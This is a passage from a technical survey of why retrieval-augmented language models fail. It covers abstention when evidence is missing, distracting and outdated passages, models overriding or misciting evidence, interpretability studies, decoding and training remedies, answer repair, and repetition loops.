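*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a newer benchmark, found the opposite effect on abstention. It used a copy of the *Minecraft* video game wiki from March 31, 2025, with 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features documented later. One of the 300 was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but not copper, so the right response is to say that the information is missing. The table gives averages for 27 models, some tested both with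 and without extra reasoning.

| Retrieval | Admitted not knowing when the answer was missing | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search more than tripled the rate at which models admitted not knowing, but Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that search made abstention slightly worse. They gave nine models questions that nobody could properly answer because the questions concerned the future, rested on a false assumption or left out necessary details. The published average for correct abstention fell from 54.7% without search to 47.7% with it, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Much of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other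 eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

These results may be compatible because the models behaved differently without retrieval. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no passages, so its rate of declining could only fall. On *DeclineCraft*, models without retrieval usually invented an answer or denied that the item existed, so they had plenty of room to improve.

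The passages probably also differ in how clearly they show that something is missing. A list of every kind of horse armor except copper makes the gap fairly obvious. But one of Xie and colleagues' questions, "What is the capital of Georgia?", could refer to the country or the US state. A retrieved page about Tbilisi could hide this ambiguity because it answers the question only for the country.

Better models won't necessarily solve this. Among the open-weight models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more accurately but were not significantly better at indicating when an answer was missing. Newer models weren't significantly better at it either.

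### Distracting passages

Some irrelevant passages are harmless. A recipe for soup is unlikely to affect an answer about a lighthouse, but a page about a different lighthouse might. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

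$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

where P is the probability that the model declines. If a page about the wrong lighthouse leaves a 30% chance of declining, its distracting effect is 0.7. The score depends on the model, but Amiraz and colleagues found that passages which distracted one model tended to distract others.

They describe four types of distracting passage. One covers a related subject, such as the birthday of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own. The other three describe a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mention a wrong answer to deny it, or present a wrong answer as merely possible. All four contain words that would fit as an answer, so they could also mislead a careless reader. Highly distracting passages reduced accuracy even when the context also included a passage with the right answer.

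Improving the search can make the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those lower down, and that reranking made those in the top five more distracting still. An irrelevant passage has to resemble a good answer to pass a careful ranking, and that resemblance can mislead the model. In the error formula, reranking can raise both r and e₂.

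*DeclineCraft* shows a similar pattern across 12 models, which admitted missing knowledge at an average rate of 59.4% with keyword search alone and 54.7% with keywords and embeddings combined. Adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered the average to 49.8%. Keyword search is therefore worth including in comparisons when a developer cares about abstention, although a system with fewer admissions may still answer more questions correctly.

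Extra detail in a question can also bring in distracting passages. Each *DeclineCraft* question opens with a short story, such as a player riding across the plains towards a fence. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that had inspired the story but did not contain the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, all ten models they tested more often gave responses stating that knowledge was missing. Removing background from only the search query might bring some of the same benefit, but the experiment doesn't test this because the researchers also removed the stories from the models' input.

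Developers can also train models to resist distraction. Amiraz and colleagues trained a model on questions paired with especially distracting passages, and its accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than that of models trained on conventional retrieval data. This changes the model instead of the search, so developers can keep a stronger ranking method.

### Outdated and conflicting sources

An outdated passage can be sufficient and still give the wrong answer. Rashtchian and Juan mention the question of how many food allergens require labels in the United States. The answer became nine when sesame joined the list in 2023. A page from 2022 would clearly support the answer "eight", so it could pass a sufficiency check. Catching the error requires a more recent page or at least a date on the old one.

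A model can also treat an old collection as if it were complete and current. When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armor, one version of Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4. A player might notice the error, but software that relied on the reply might not. In responses to unanswerable questions, models denied that the item or feature existed 13.8% of the time after one search, compared with 32.4% without retrieval.

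When retrieved passages conflict, a model is left to choose between sources. Joren and colleagues classify contradictory context as insufficient unless it also gives a way to resolve the contradiction. Often the model should report the disagreement, but *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

Instructions to abstain don't always help when the evidence is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes tests with small models that received five passages per question. In the misleading condition, one passage gave a plausible but wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four contained no answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

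This test is very demanding because when the only relevant passage is wrong, a model can notice the mistake only from what it learned in training, and many users want their systems to follow the documents. The test is therefore good evidence that an instruction can't make up for a bad source, but weaker evidence about what models do when two passages visibly disagree.

### Searching again

A system can search again if its first search misses needed evidence. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medicines and diet but not the allergic reactions. A checking model compares the question with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, detects the omission,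 and triggers a search for terms such as "rashes". The system writes its final answer once the checking model classifies the evidence as complete.

Google reports that its product has up to 34% higher accuracy than standard RAG. On FramesQA, a set of 824 questions that often require several documents, the product answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four collections. But these figures come from Google's own product announcement, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the sufficiency check from that of other additions, such as planning and query rewriting. Google also doesn't report how often the product declines to answer when the answer is missing.

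Repeated search helped much less on *DeclineCraft*, where up to two extra rounds raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered admissions of missing knowledge by 10. This is probably partly because the questions differ. In FramesQA, the second search often depends on the first, as when a system has to identify two television finales before it can look up their lengths. In *DeclineCraft*, the first search already returned the target passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so further searches could add little.

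Whether extra searches are worthwhile therefore depends partly on how often the documents contain the answer. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the *DeclineCraft* averages imply that extra searches help only when more than about 93% of questions are answerable. Xie and colleagues found a similar limit with OpenAI's o4-mini. Its accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while abstention kept getting worse.

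A system can also retrieve more passages in a single search. With eight models, Thakur and colleagues found that retrieving ten passages instead of five raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.2% and lowered admissions of missing knowledge from 52.4% to 49.9%. Splitting the wiki better might raise accuracy without adding passages, because it could keep a fact next to the name or date that identifies it. Thakur and colleagues didn't test this, since they split the wiki the same way throughout, into pieces of about 1,500 characters.

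### Checking the evidence before answering

A system can also use a sufficiency check to decide whether to answer at all. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues for running the check before the model writes, partly because a finished answer gives little sign of missing evidence. It reports a test on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news stories that no model could have learned in training. Four methods that used the finished answer to rank sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence scored between 0.503 and 0.520, where 0.5 is chance.

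Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals, a sufficiency check and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and questions, but it did not help Gemma on MuSiQue. Developers can choose the threshold, making it stricter for medical questions than for a pub quiz.

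Training a model to abstain can have a much larger effect, but also a larger downside. In Thakur and colleagues' tests with one search, Trust-Align 3B, a small Qwen model trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. That could suit a system that passes difficult questions to a person, but it would frustrate most people using the model on its own.

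### How an early error spreads

When a model searches in several steps, a mistake in one step can determine what it looks for next. Suppose a user asks which river runs through the town where a lighthouse's architect was born. The first search correctly finds that the architect was Thomas Reeve, but the second returns a biography of another Thomas Reeve, born in a different town. The third search finds good evidence for which river runs through that town, but the model's answer is wrong because it has the wrong town.

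If each of three necessary searches independently has a 90% chance of succeeding, all three succeed only 73% of the time. The system may recover from a failed search if it notices the problem, but Mishra and colleagues explain that a false intermediate claim can shape the next query, which may then return passages that seem to confirm it. In the example, a search for "Thomas Reeve" and the wrong town would probably find more pages about the wrong man. They also describe query drift, in which repeated rewriting moves the search away from the user's original question.

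Thakur and colleagues describe a case in which later searches undid a correct decision. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the old *Minecraft* wiki. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used it to answer the question.

Checking each intermediate answer against the original question could prevent some of these errors. But Mishra and colleagues point out that a model reviewing its own work may share the bias that caused the mistake. They describe how such errors spread but don't measure how often this happens. In the lighthouse search, a check on the third step could confirm that the river runs through the town but miss that the town is the wrong one, unless the check also went back to the biography.

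## When the model misuses evidence it was given

A model can have the right passage in its context and still write something the passage doesn't contain. In the error formula above, these mistakes make up e₁, the error rate on questions where the search returned enough evidence.

Suppose the context contains a leaflet that gives a lighthouse's opening date as 1817, and a page about a second lighthouse designed by Thomas Reeve. The model may write 1871 because it learned that date in training (an evidence override). It may add a detail that neither text contains, such as the name of the mayor who lit the first lamp. It may combine the texts wrongly and name Reeve as the architect of the first lighthouse. Or it may produce the right date from parametric knowledge and then cite whichever text looks closest, in which case a reader who checks the citation may find nothing wrong.

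Added details can be hard to spot because they often share a sentence with something true. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth. The source article reported that a woman "could be sentenced to 15 years in prison". The model's summary repeated this but added an arrest date, March 26, which the article didn't support.

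### How often models override evidence

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of search from failures to use what the search found. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from Wikipedia, into smaller questions called facets. One HotpotQA question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. Its facets are who played in the game and whether Billy Vessels won the trophy.

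The system retrieved five passages for each facet. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered each facet in three modes. In strict mode, the model had to use only the passages, and return "NO_ANSWER" if they didn't clearly support an answer. In soft mode, it could also use its general knowledge, and in the third mode it had no passages. A separate classifier scored each passage's support for an answer as the probability that the passage implies the answer minus the probability that it contradicts it. Elchafei and colleagues compared the modes and gave each facet one of five labels.

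| Label | Definition | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and strict mode returns no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | The search finds relevant passages, but strict mode fails while soft mode or no retrieval succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on topic but contradict the answer or fail to support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | The model fails without retrieval but succeeds in strict mode | 38.1% | 37.6% |
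| Robust | All three modes give correct and consistent answers | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find any, but the labels don't really support this. A case is labeled "overridden" when strict mode fails and soft mode succeeds, and the same pattern should appear when the passages lack an answer that the model already has in its parametric knowledge. This happened in the Heisman example, where the model declined in strict mode to say whether Vessels won the trophy. The case is labeled "overridden" even though the published explanation calls the evidence insufficient.

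The differences between models are another reason to doubt the labels. All three models worked from the same retrieved passages, so the label for failed searches should be about equally common for each. It applied to 20.6% of Gemini's medical facets, 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's and 0.1% of Llama's. The labels clearly depend on how each model responds, and an unknown share of the "overridden" facets probably had insufficient passages.

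The paper's summary also reports that strict grounding did worse than no retrieval in 30% of cases. But the results section uses the same figure for questions that got worse in soft mode, so it is unclear what the 30% counts. On the medical questions, strict mode's average scores were lower than those without retrieval for all three models, on both simple and complex questions. For Gemini on complex questions, the score for overlap with the reference answer was 0.176 in strict mode and 0.340 without retrieval. Soft mode matched or beat no retrieval in all these comparisons, so the passages were useful. Much of the loss in strict mode may come from the instruction to decline, since "NO_ANSWER" scores zero.

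A more direct test is to show a model a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with 450 facts, such as who directed a film. Each prompt contained one sentence confidently stating a wrong answer, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

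They did so more often if they had already answered. When they first answered from parametric knowledge and then read that a new source disagreed, Claude followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The models were less likely to follow the source on well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the most obscure third, but only 53.8% of the best-known third.

The form of the evidence also affects how often models follow it. Jeripity Venkata compares two older experiments with seemingly opposite results. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent throughout, and models followed them about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original person, which may make the trained answer more probable.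 Retrieved pages are also rarely as direct as one sentence placed just before the question, so 98% is probably close to the upper limit of how often a model follows its evidence.

### Citations attached afterwards

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that source to make it. A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation by writing an answer from parametric knowledge and then finding a passage that fits. They call this post-rationalization and report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

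Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B. The model first answered a question from five passages, citing one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again. The original source stayed in the context, so there was no good reason for the citation to change.

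A model sometimes changes its citation without changing its answer. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

Across four sets of questions, 2.9% to 14.8% of cited claims followed the planted words. The rate was zero without those words, because removing them restores the original prompt. The 57% figure came from a much larger model and a different version of the test, so the results aren't directly comparable.

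The planting test shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from parametric knowledge, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then picked the wrong number to cite. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a passage with planted words does contain part of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. That explanation seems implausible for the cartoon, but they didn't check by hand how often it applies.

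They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. This result makes sense because a correct answer earned full reward in training even if its citation was wrong. However, the agents were given five fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

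### Reading and recall inside the model

Language models process text through a stack of layers, most of which contain attention heads and feed-forward networks. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feed-forward networks transform the information at each token and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token, from which the model computes the probabilities for the next token. In the lighthouse example, an attention head might carry "1817" from the leaflet while a feed-forward network raises the probability of "1871".

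*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measured both contributions in Llama 2 7B, using responses from RAGTruth. Its context score measures how similar the word being written is to the parts of the passage that an attention head attends to most. Its knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's provisional prediction of the next word. Hallucinated responses had lower average context scores than truthful ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be "copying heads", which reproduce earlier tokens.

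These are correlations, so Sun and colleagues also changed the model directly. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to similar components nearby.

This is causal evidence that these components matter when the model writes truthful text, but weaker evidence that they caused the original hallucinations. Damaging a component can ruin a good answer even if hallucinations usually come from some other fault. A tenfold increase may also be far outside the network's normal range.

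A milder intervention comes closer to testing the explanation. When the two scores indicate a likely hallucination, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers more truthful overall, but the method only partly solved the problem.

Sun and colleagues found that in 77.5% of hallucination cases, as judged by GPT-4o, the attention heads had focused on the part of the source that showed the error. This suggests that the model usually finds the right text but loses the information before it writes the answer.

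Later work complicates this account. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined two newer Llama models as they wrote long reports with citations. Feed-forward networks were more active for correct citations than for wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reading and recall simply competed. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can help confirm what a source contains. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Dassen and colleagues looked only at the citation number and measured the size of a network's output instead of its effect on the predicted words. Their evidence is also correlational.

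*LUMINA* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the scores used in research of this kind were shown to correlate with hallucination, but not confirmed to measure the use of context and knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, in experiments, heads favoring context and heads favoring memory switched roles when the conflict between context and memory changed slightly. A fix aimed at particular heads may therefore fail on slightly different prompts.

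### Tracing evidence through the layers

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through the whole network by building attribution graphs, in which each node is a token at one layer and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to a later one. They used questions from three tests, including HotpotQA, that require combining several passages. For each test, they compared 500 correct answers by Llama 3 8B with 500 wrong ones.

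Correct answers had longer paths through the network and more connections between tokens, and they relied more on the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18). Wrong answers depended more on the early layers and on a few dominant tokens. Guo and colleagues interpret the second pattern as shallow matching between the question and the passages. The comparison is correlational, so harder questions could produce both messier graphs and more wrong answers.

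The next analysis covered 667 questions whose contexts deliberately mixed useful passages with distracting ones. In correct answers, more of the early processing connected the question's words to one another, while in wrong answers the question connected more strongly to answer words that matched the retrieved text. The model seemed to pick up a plausible phrase before it had processed the question's meaning.

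To test this idea, Guo and colleagues changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the model's own answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

The experiment shows that changing attention can improve answers, but Guo and colleagues made all three changes together, so it's unclear which one helped. They also used the same 667 questions to find the problem and to test the solution, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

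Guo and colleagues' remedy is nearly the opposite of the one in *ReDeEP*, which strengthens the influence of the context. The remedies probably differ because the two studies look at different mistakes. Sun and colleagues studied answers that strayed from an accurate source, while Guo and colleagues gave the model distracting passages that it needed to resist. A developer who strengthens the context's influence to stop the model from overriding its sources may make it easier to distract.

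### Position and length

A useful passage can lose influence simply because there is more text around it. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention, equal to 1, among all the tokens it can read. Suppose one token scores s points higher than all the others, which score the same. In a context of n tokens, its share is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

With s = 7, the share is 52% in a context of 1,000 tokens but 3.5% in one of 30,000. Real models have many attention heads, and training can make them much more selective, so this calculation explains why a longer context might hurt but doesn't predict how much.

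The position of evidence in the context can also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally used evidence best near the beginning or end of a long context and worst in the middle. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that long contexts weaken the influence of relevant text. But the models Liu and colleagues tested are several generations old, and the effect may be different in current ones. Position could also have affected the planting test, because Khan and Bhuyan always added the four words at the end of a passage.

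Evidence can still outweigh memorised answers when the model is given a lot of text. Jeripity Venkata cites an older study in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. Many passages that agree may override parametric knowledge, even if a detail that appears in only one of them is easier to miss.

The length of the answer may matter too. Dassen and colleagues warn of "attribution drift", in which a model loses track of its sources as it writes, but their data don't test this directly. The larger of their two models wrote longer reports, averaging about 1,091 tokens against 782, but 19% of its citations were wrong, compared with 31% for the smaller one. Measuring the effect of length would require comparing early and late citations by the same model.

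### Giving the context more weight

Context-aware decoding tries to prevent overrides by changing how the model picks each token. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), which introduced the method, has the model compute its probabilities twice, once with the retrieved text and once without. It then favors tokens that the text made more probable:

$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

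Here y_t is a possible next token, c is the retrieved text, x is the question and y_{<t} is the answer so far. The symbol ∝ means the method rescales the results to sum to one. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Experiments on conflicts between context and memory have used α = 1.

In the lighthouse example, the leaflet gives 1817 but the model learned 1871. Suppose each year is a single token and the probabilities are as follows.

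| Token | Without the leaflet | With the leaflet | After the adjustment, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1817 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 1871 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would pick 1871 even with the leaflet in the context. The adjustment gives 1817 a weight of 0.45 × (0.45 / 0.10) = 2.03, and 1871 a weight of 0.55 × (0.55 / 0.90) = 0.34. After rescaling, 1817 has a probability of 86%, so greedy decoding picks it instead.

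The same formula can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *CoCoA* (2025) explains that a fixed α can correct too strongly when context and memory already agree. Suppose the model already gives 1817 a probability of 0.99, and the leaflet also mentions that construction began in 1815. With the leaflet in the context, 1817 falls to 0.90 and 1815 rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Because the leaflet made 1815 ten times as probable, the formula gives it a weight of 1 and gives 1817 a weight of 0.82, so the method picks the wrong year. Newer versions therefore adjust the strength of the correction at each token, according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

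### Rewarding answers that match the evidence

Developers can also train a model to stay closer to its evidence. EvidenceRL, the method of Tamo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each case, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more probable. The score is

$$r = r_f + r_c + 2\left(\frac{g+1}{2}\right)$$

The term r_f is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise, and r_c measures correctness from 0 to 1. The grounding score g runs from −1 to 1. A separate classifier computes it by comparing the model's reasoning with each piece of evidence and keeping the strongest result, whether support or contradiction.

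Grounding affects this score so much that a well-supported wrong answer can earn more than a correct one that conflicts with the evidence. A correct answer in the right format with g = −0.8 earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 points, while a wrong answer in the right format with g = 0.6 earns 1 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.6.

Accuracy usually improved too. Tamo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 cardiac cases, in which a model had to suggest diagnoses from a patient's record and any retrieved documents. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of predictions that were correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, while the share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, rose from 37.0 to 54.5.

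Most of the accuracy gain came from rewarding correct diagnoses. Removing the grounding reward raised F1 to 57.5 but lowered the average grounding score from 77.0 to 56.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. The results also varied by model. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of correct and well-supported predictions rose only from 31.0% to 38.0%.

The method also helped on bar exam questions, where the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers with good support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions.

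These gains may be somewhat inflated because the classifier that scored the answers in training also measured the results. Tamo and colleagues repeated the medical measurements with an independent classifier. Correct and well-supported predictions still increased for all five models, so the improvement is probably real, but the increases were 1 to 16 points, compared with nearly 30 for the best model under the original classifier. The classifier checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the evidence, so a model could still reach an answer some other way and then write reasoning that fits the evidence.

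### Repairing the answer afterwards

A system can also check an answer after the model has written it and fix the unsupported parts. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried this on 916 RAGTruth responses that a detector had flagged. They split the responses into 7,926 claims, and a language model checked each one against the source and marked 3,014 for repair.

The researchers compared deleting those claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a final check, the system deleted the claim. Three LLM judges then decided whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination. The last three columns show how far the share of hallucinated answers fell, in percentage points.

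| Repair | Text kept | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64.3% | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deletion worked best by this measure but removed more than a third of the text. In the prison example, it removed the prison term along with the unsupported arrest date. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison", which is clearly better. Replacement was sometimes much worse. For one restaurant, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

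The checking step also flagged too much. Among claims that could be compared with human labels, only 40% of those it marked for repair overlapped with text that annotators had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had found clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of the text in this group on average.

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the size of the effect differed widely. The Gemma judge flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer, before and after repair, including almost all the clean ones. The trade-off between removing errors and keeping content is therefore more certain than any of the percentages. Nobody tested whether readers preferred the repaired answers.

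### When the document is wrong

These remedies mostly depend on the evidence being right. If the leaflet misprints the lighthouse's opening date, context-aware decoding will make the model more likely to repeat the error, and EvidenceRL will reward it for doing so. Every contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test was false, so the models gave a wrong answer whenever they followed one, which was 98% of the time. To be accurate, they should have overridden their evidence much more often.

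Overriding the supplied evidence is not always a failure, but a model can't simply follow whichever source seems more familiar. If a contract allows 60 days for payment, the correct answer about that contract is 60, even if the model was trained mostly on contracts that allow 30. On a general history question, though, a well-known date may deserve more trust than an anonymous web page.

Developers can tell the model which source to prefer, but this works unevenly. Jeripity Venkata found that five models followed a false sentence in the document nearly every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

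*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) argues that decoding should be able to favor either source. It describes existing methods with one formula:

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_{\text{ctx}}(y)^{\tau}$$

Here p_prior is a token's probability without the retrieved text and p_ctx is its probability with it. At τ = 0 the text has no effect, τ = 1 gives ordinary decoding, and τ = 2 is the same as context-aware decoding with α = 1. In the example above, τ = 0.5 would lower the probability of the leaflet's date from 45% to 23%, which helps if the date is a misprint but otherwise makes the correct date less likely. Choosing τ is hard when the system has no way to tell whether the retrieved text or the model's prior is right.

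Training can help a model resist bad evidence, but so far only to a limited extent. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports a test on questions that came with misleading context and that a model always got wrong with ordinary RAG prompting. After training designed to balance context and parametric knowledge, the model answered 32.7% correctly, compared with 18.7% and 19.9% after two more conventional kinds of training.

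For many uses, the model can report the conflict instead of settling it. It could answer that the leaflet gives 1817 but other sources date the opening to 1871, and let the user check. If it substitutes its own date without saying so, the user can't tell a sensible correction from a hallucination.

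## Why language models repeat themselves

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to list the 88 official constellations. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the other 41 were all "Volans", although the numbering continued correctly to 88. The model fell into repetition in 7 of 8 attempts at this prompt.

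### Loops, lists and circular reasoning

Lazaridis and colleagues call a collapsed list like this a soft loop. In a tight loop, a model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches its length limit. Their detection program reports a tight loop if the text ends with at least three exact copies of a run of 5 to 40 tokens. It reports a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines have the same content once it strips the numbering.

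A model can also get stuck in a loop without repeating its exact words. Gemma 4 31B could spend thousands of tokens trying to name one episode of the series *The Wire*, repeatedly proposing "The Detail" and rejecting it. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping. A program that looks for repeated text will miss it as long as the wording keeps changing.

Some repetition is correct. Songs have choruses, code reuses the same commands, and a user may ask for the same sentence ten times. So a high repetition score doesn't prove that a text is faulty, and a fix that blocks every repeat will also damage good text.

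### Measuring repetition

An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and a bigram is a run of two. The measure rep-n, which Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, and many others use, is

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

Suppose a text consists of "the cat sat" written three times. Its 9 words form 8 bigrams, but only 3 are distinct: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the". So rep-2 is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. The human-written Wikipedia text in Li and colleagues' tests scored about 0.04, so a good score is low but not zero.

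The choice of n in rep-n can hide repetition. If each word, number and punctuation mark in "48. Volans; 49. Volans; 50. Volans;" is one token, every run of four tokens contains a number that appears nowhere else, so rep-4 is zero. For a long list of this kind, rep-2 would be close to 0.5.

A second measure shows how far one phrase dominates a text. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, define coverage as

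$$\text{coverage} = \max_r \frac{N \times \text{count}(r)}{T}$$

Here r is a phrase of N tokens, count(r) is how often it occurs, and T is the length of the text. With N = 3, "the cat sat" covers all nine words of the example, so coverage is 1. If the same nine words ended an otherwise varied text of 90 words, coverage would be 0.1. Lee and colleagues count a text as degenerate when its coverage passes a fixed threshold, to distinguish a loop from a phrase that merely recurs.

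Self-BLEU compares several outputs with each other, whereas the previous two measures look within one text. It is useful when, for example, ten bedtime stories all open with the same character. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the others as references, then averages the results, so a high value means the outputs resemble each other. It is a poor test for loops, because ten outputs could each loop on a different phrase and still score low.

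### How each copy makes the next more likely

In the looping camping list, the model first writes "a torch, spare batteries" because those words are probable in such a list. When it later writes "a" again, the earlier "a torch" in its context makes "torch" more probable than it was the first time. A second copy of the phrase raises that probability further, and after a few more copies the alternatives have almost no probability left.

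Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random words, and repeated each one up to 100 times. They then recorded the probability that a model with 750 million weights gave each token in each copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

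Even the random sentences showed the effect, but the probability rose faster and further for sentences that were more probable to begin with. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it favours probable sentences, and these reinforce themselves most.

Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue earlier patterns. When the text reaches "spare", an induction head attends to "batteries", the word that followed an earlier "spare", and raises its probability. The same behaviour keeps a character's name consistent through a story. But in a loop, each new copy gives the head another match with the same continuation.

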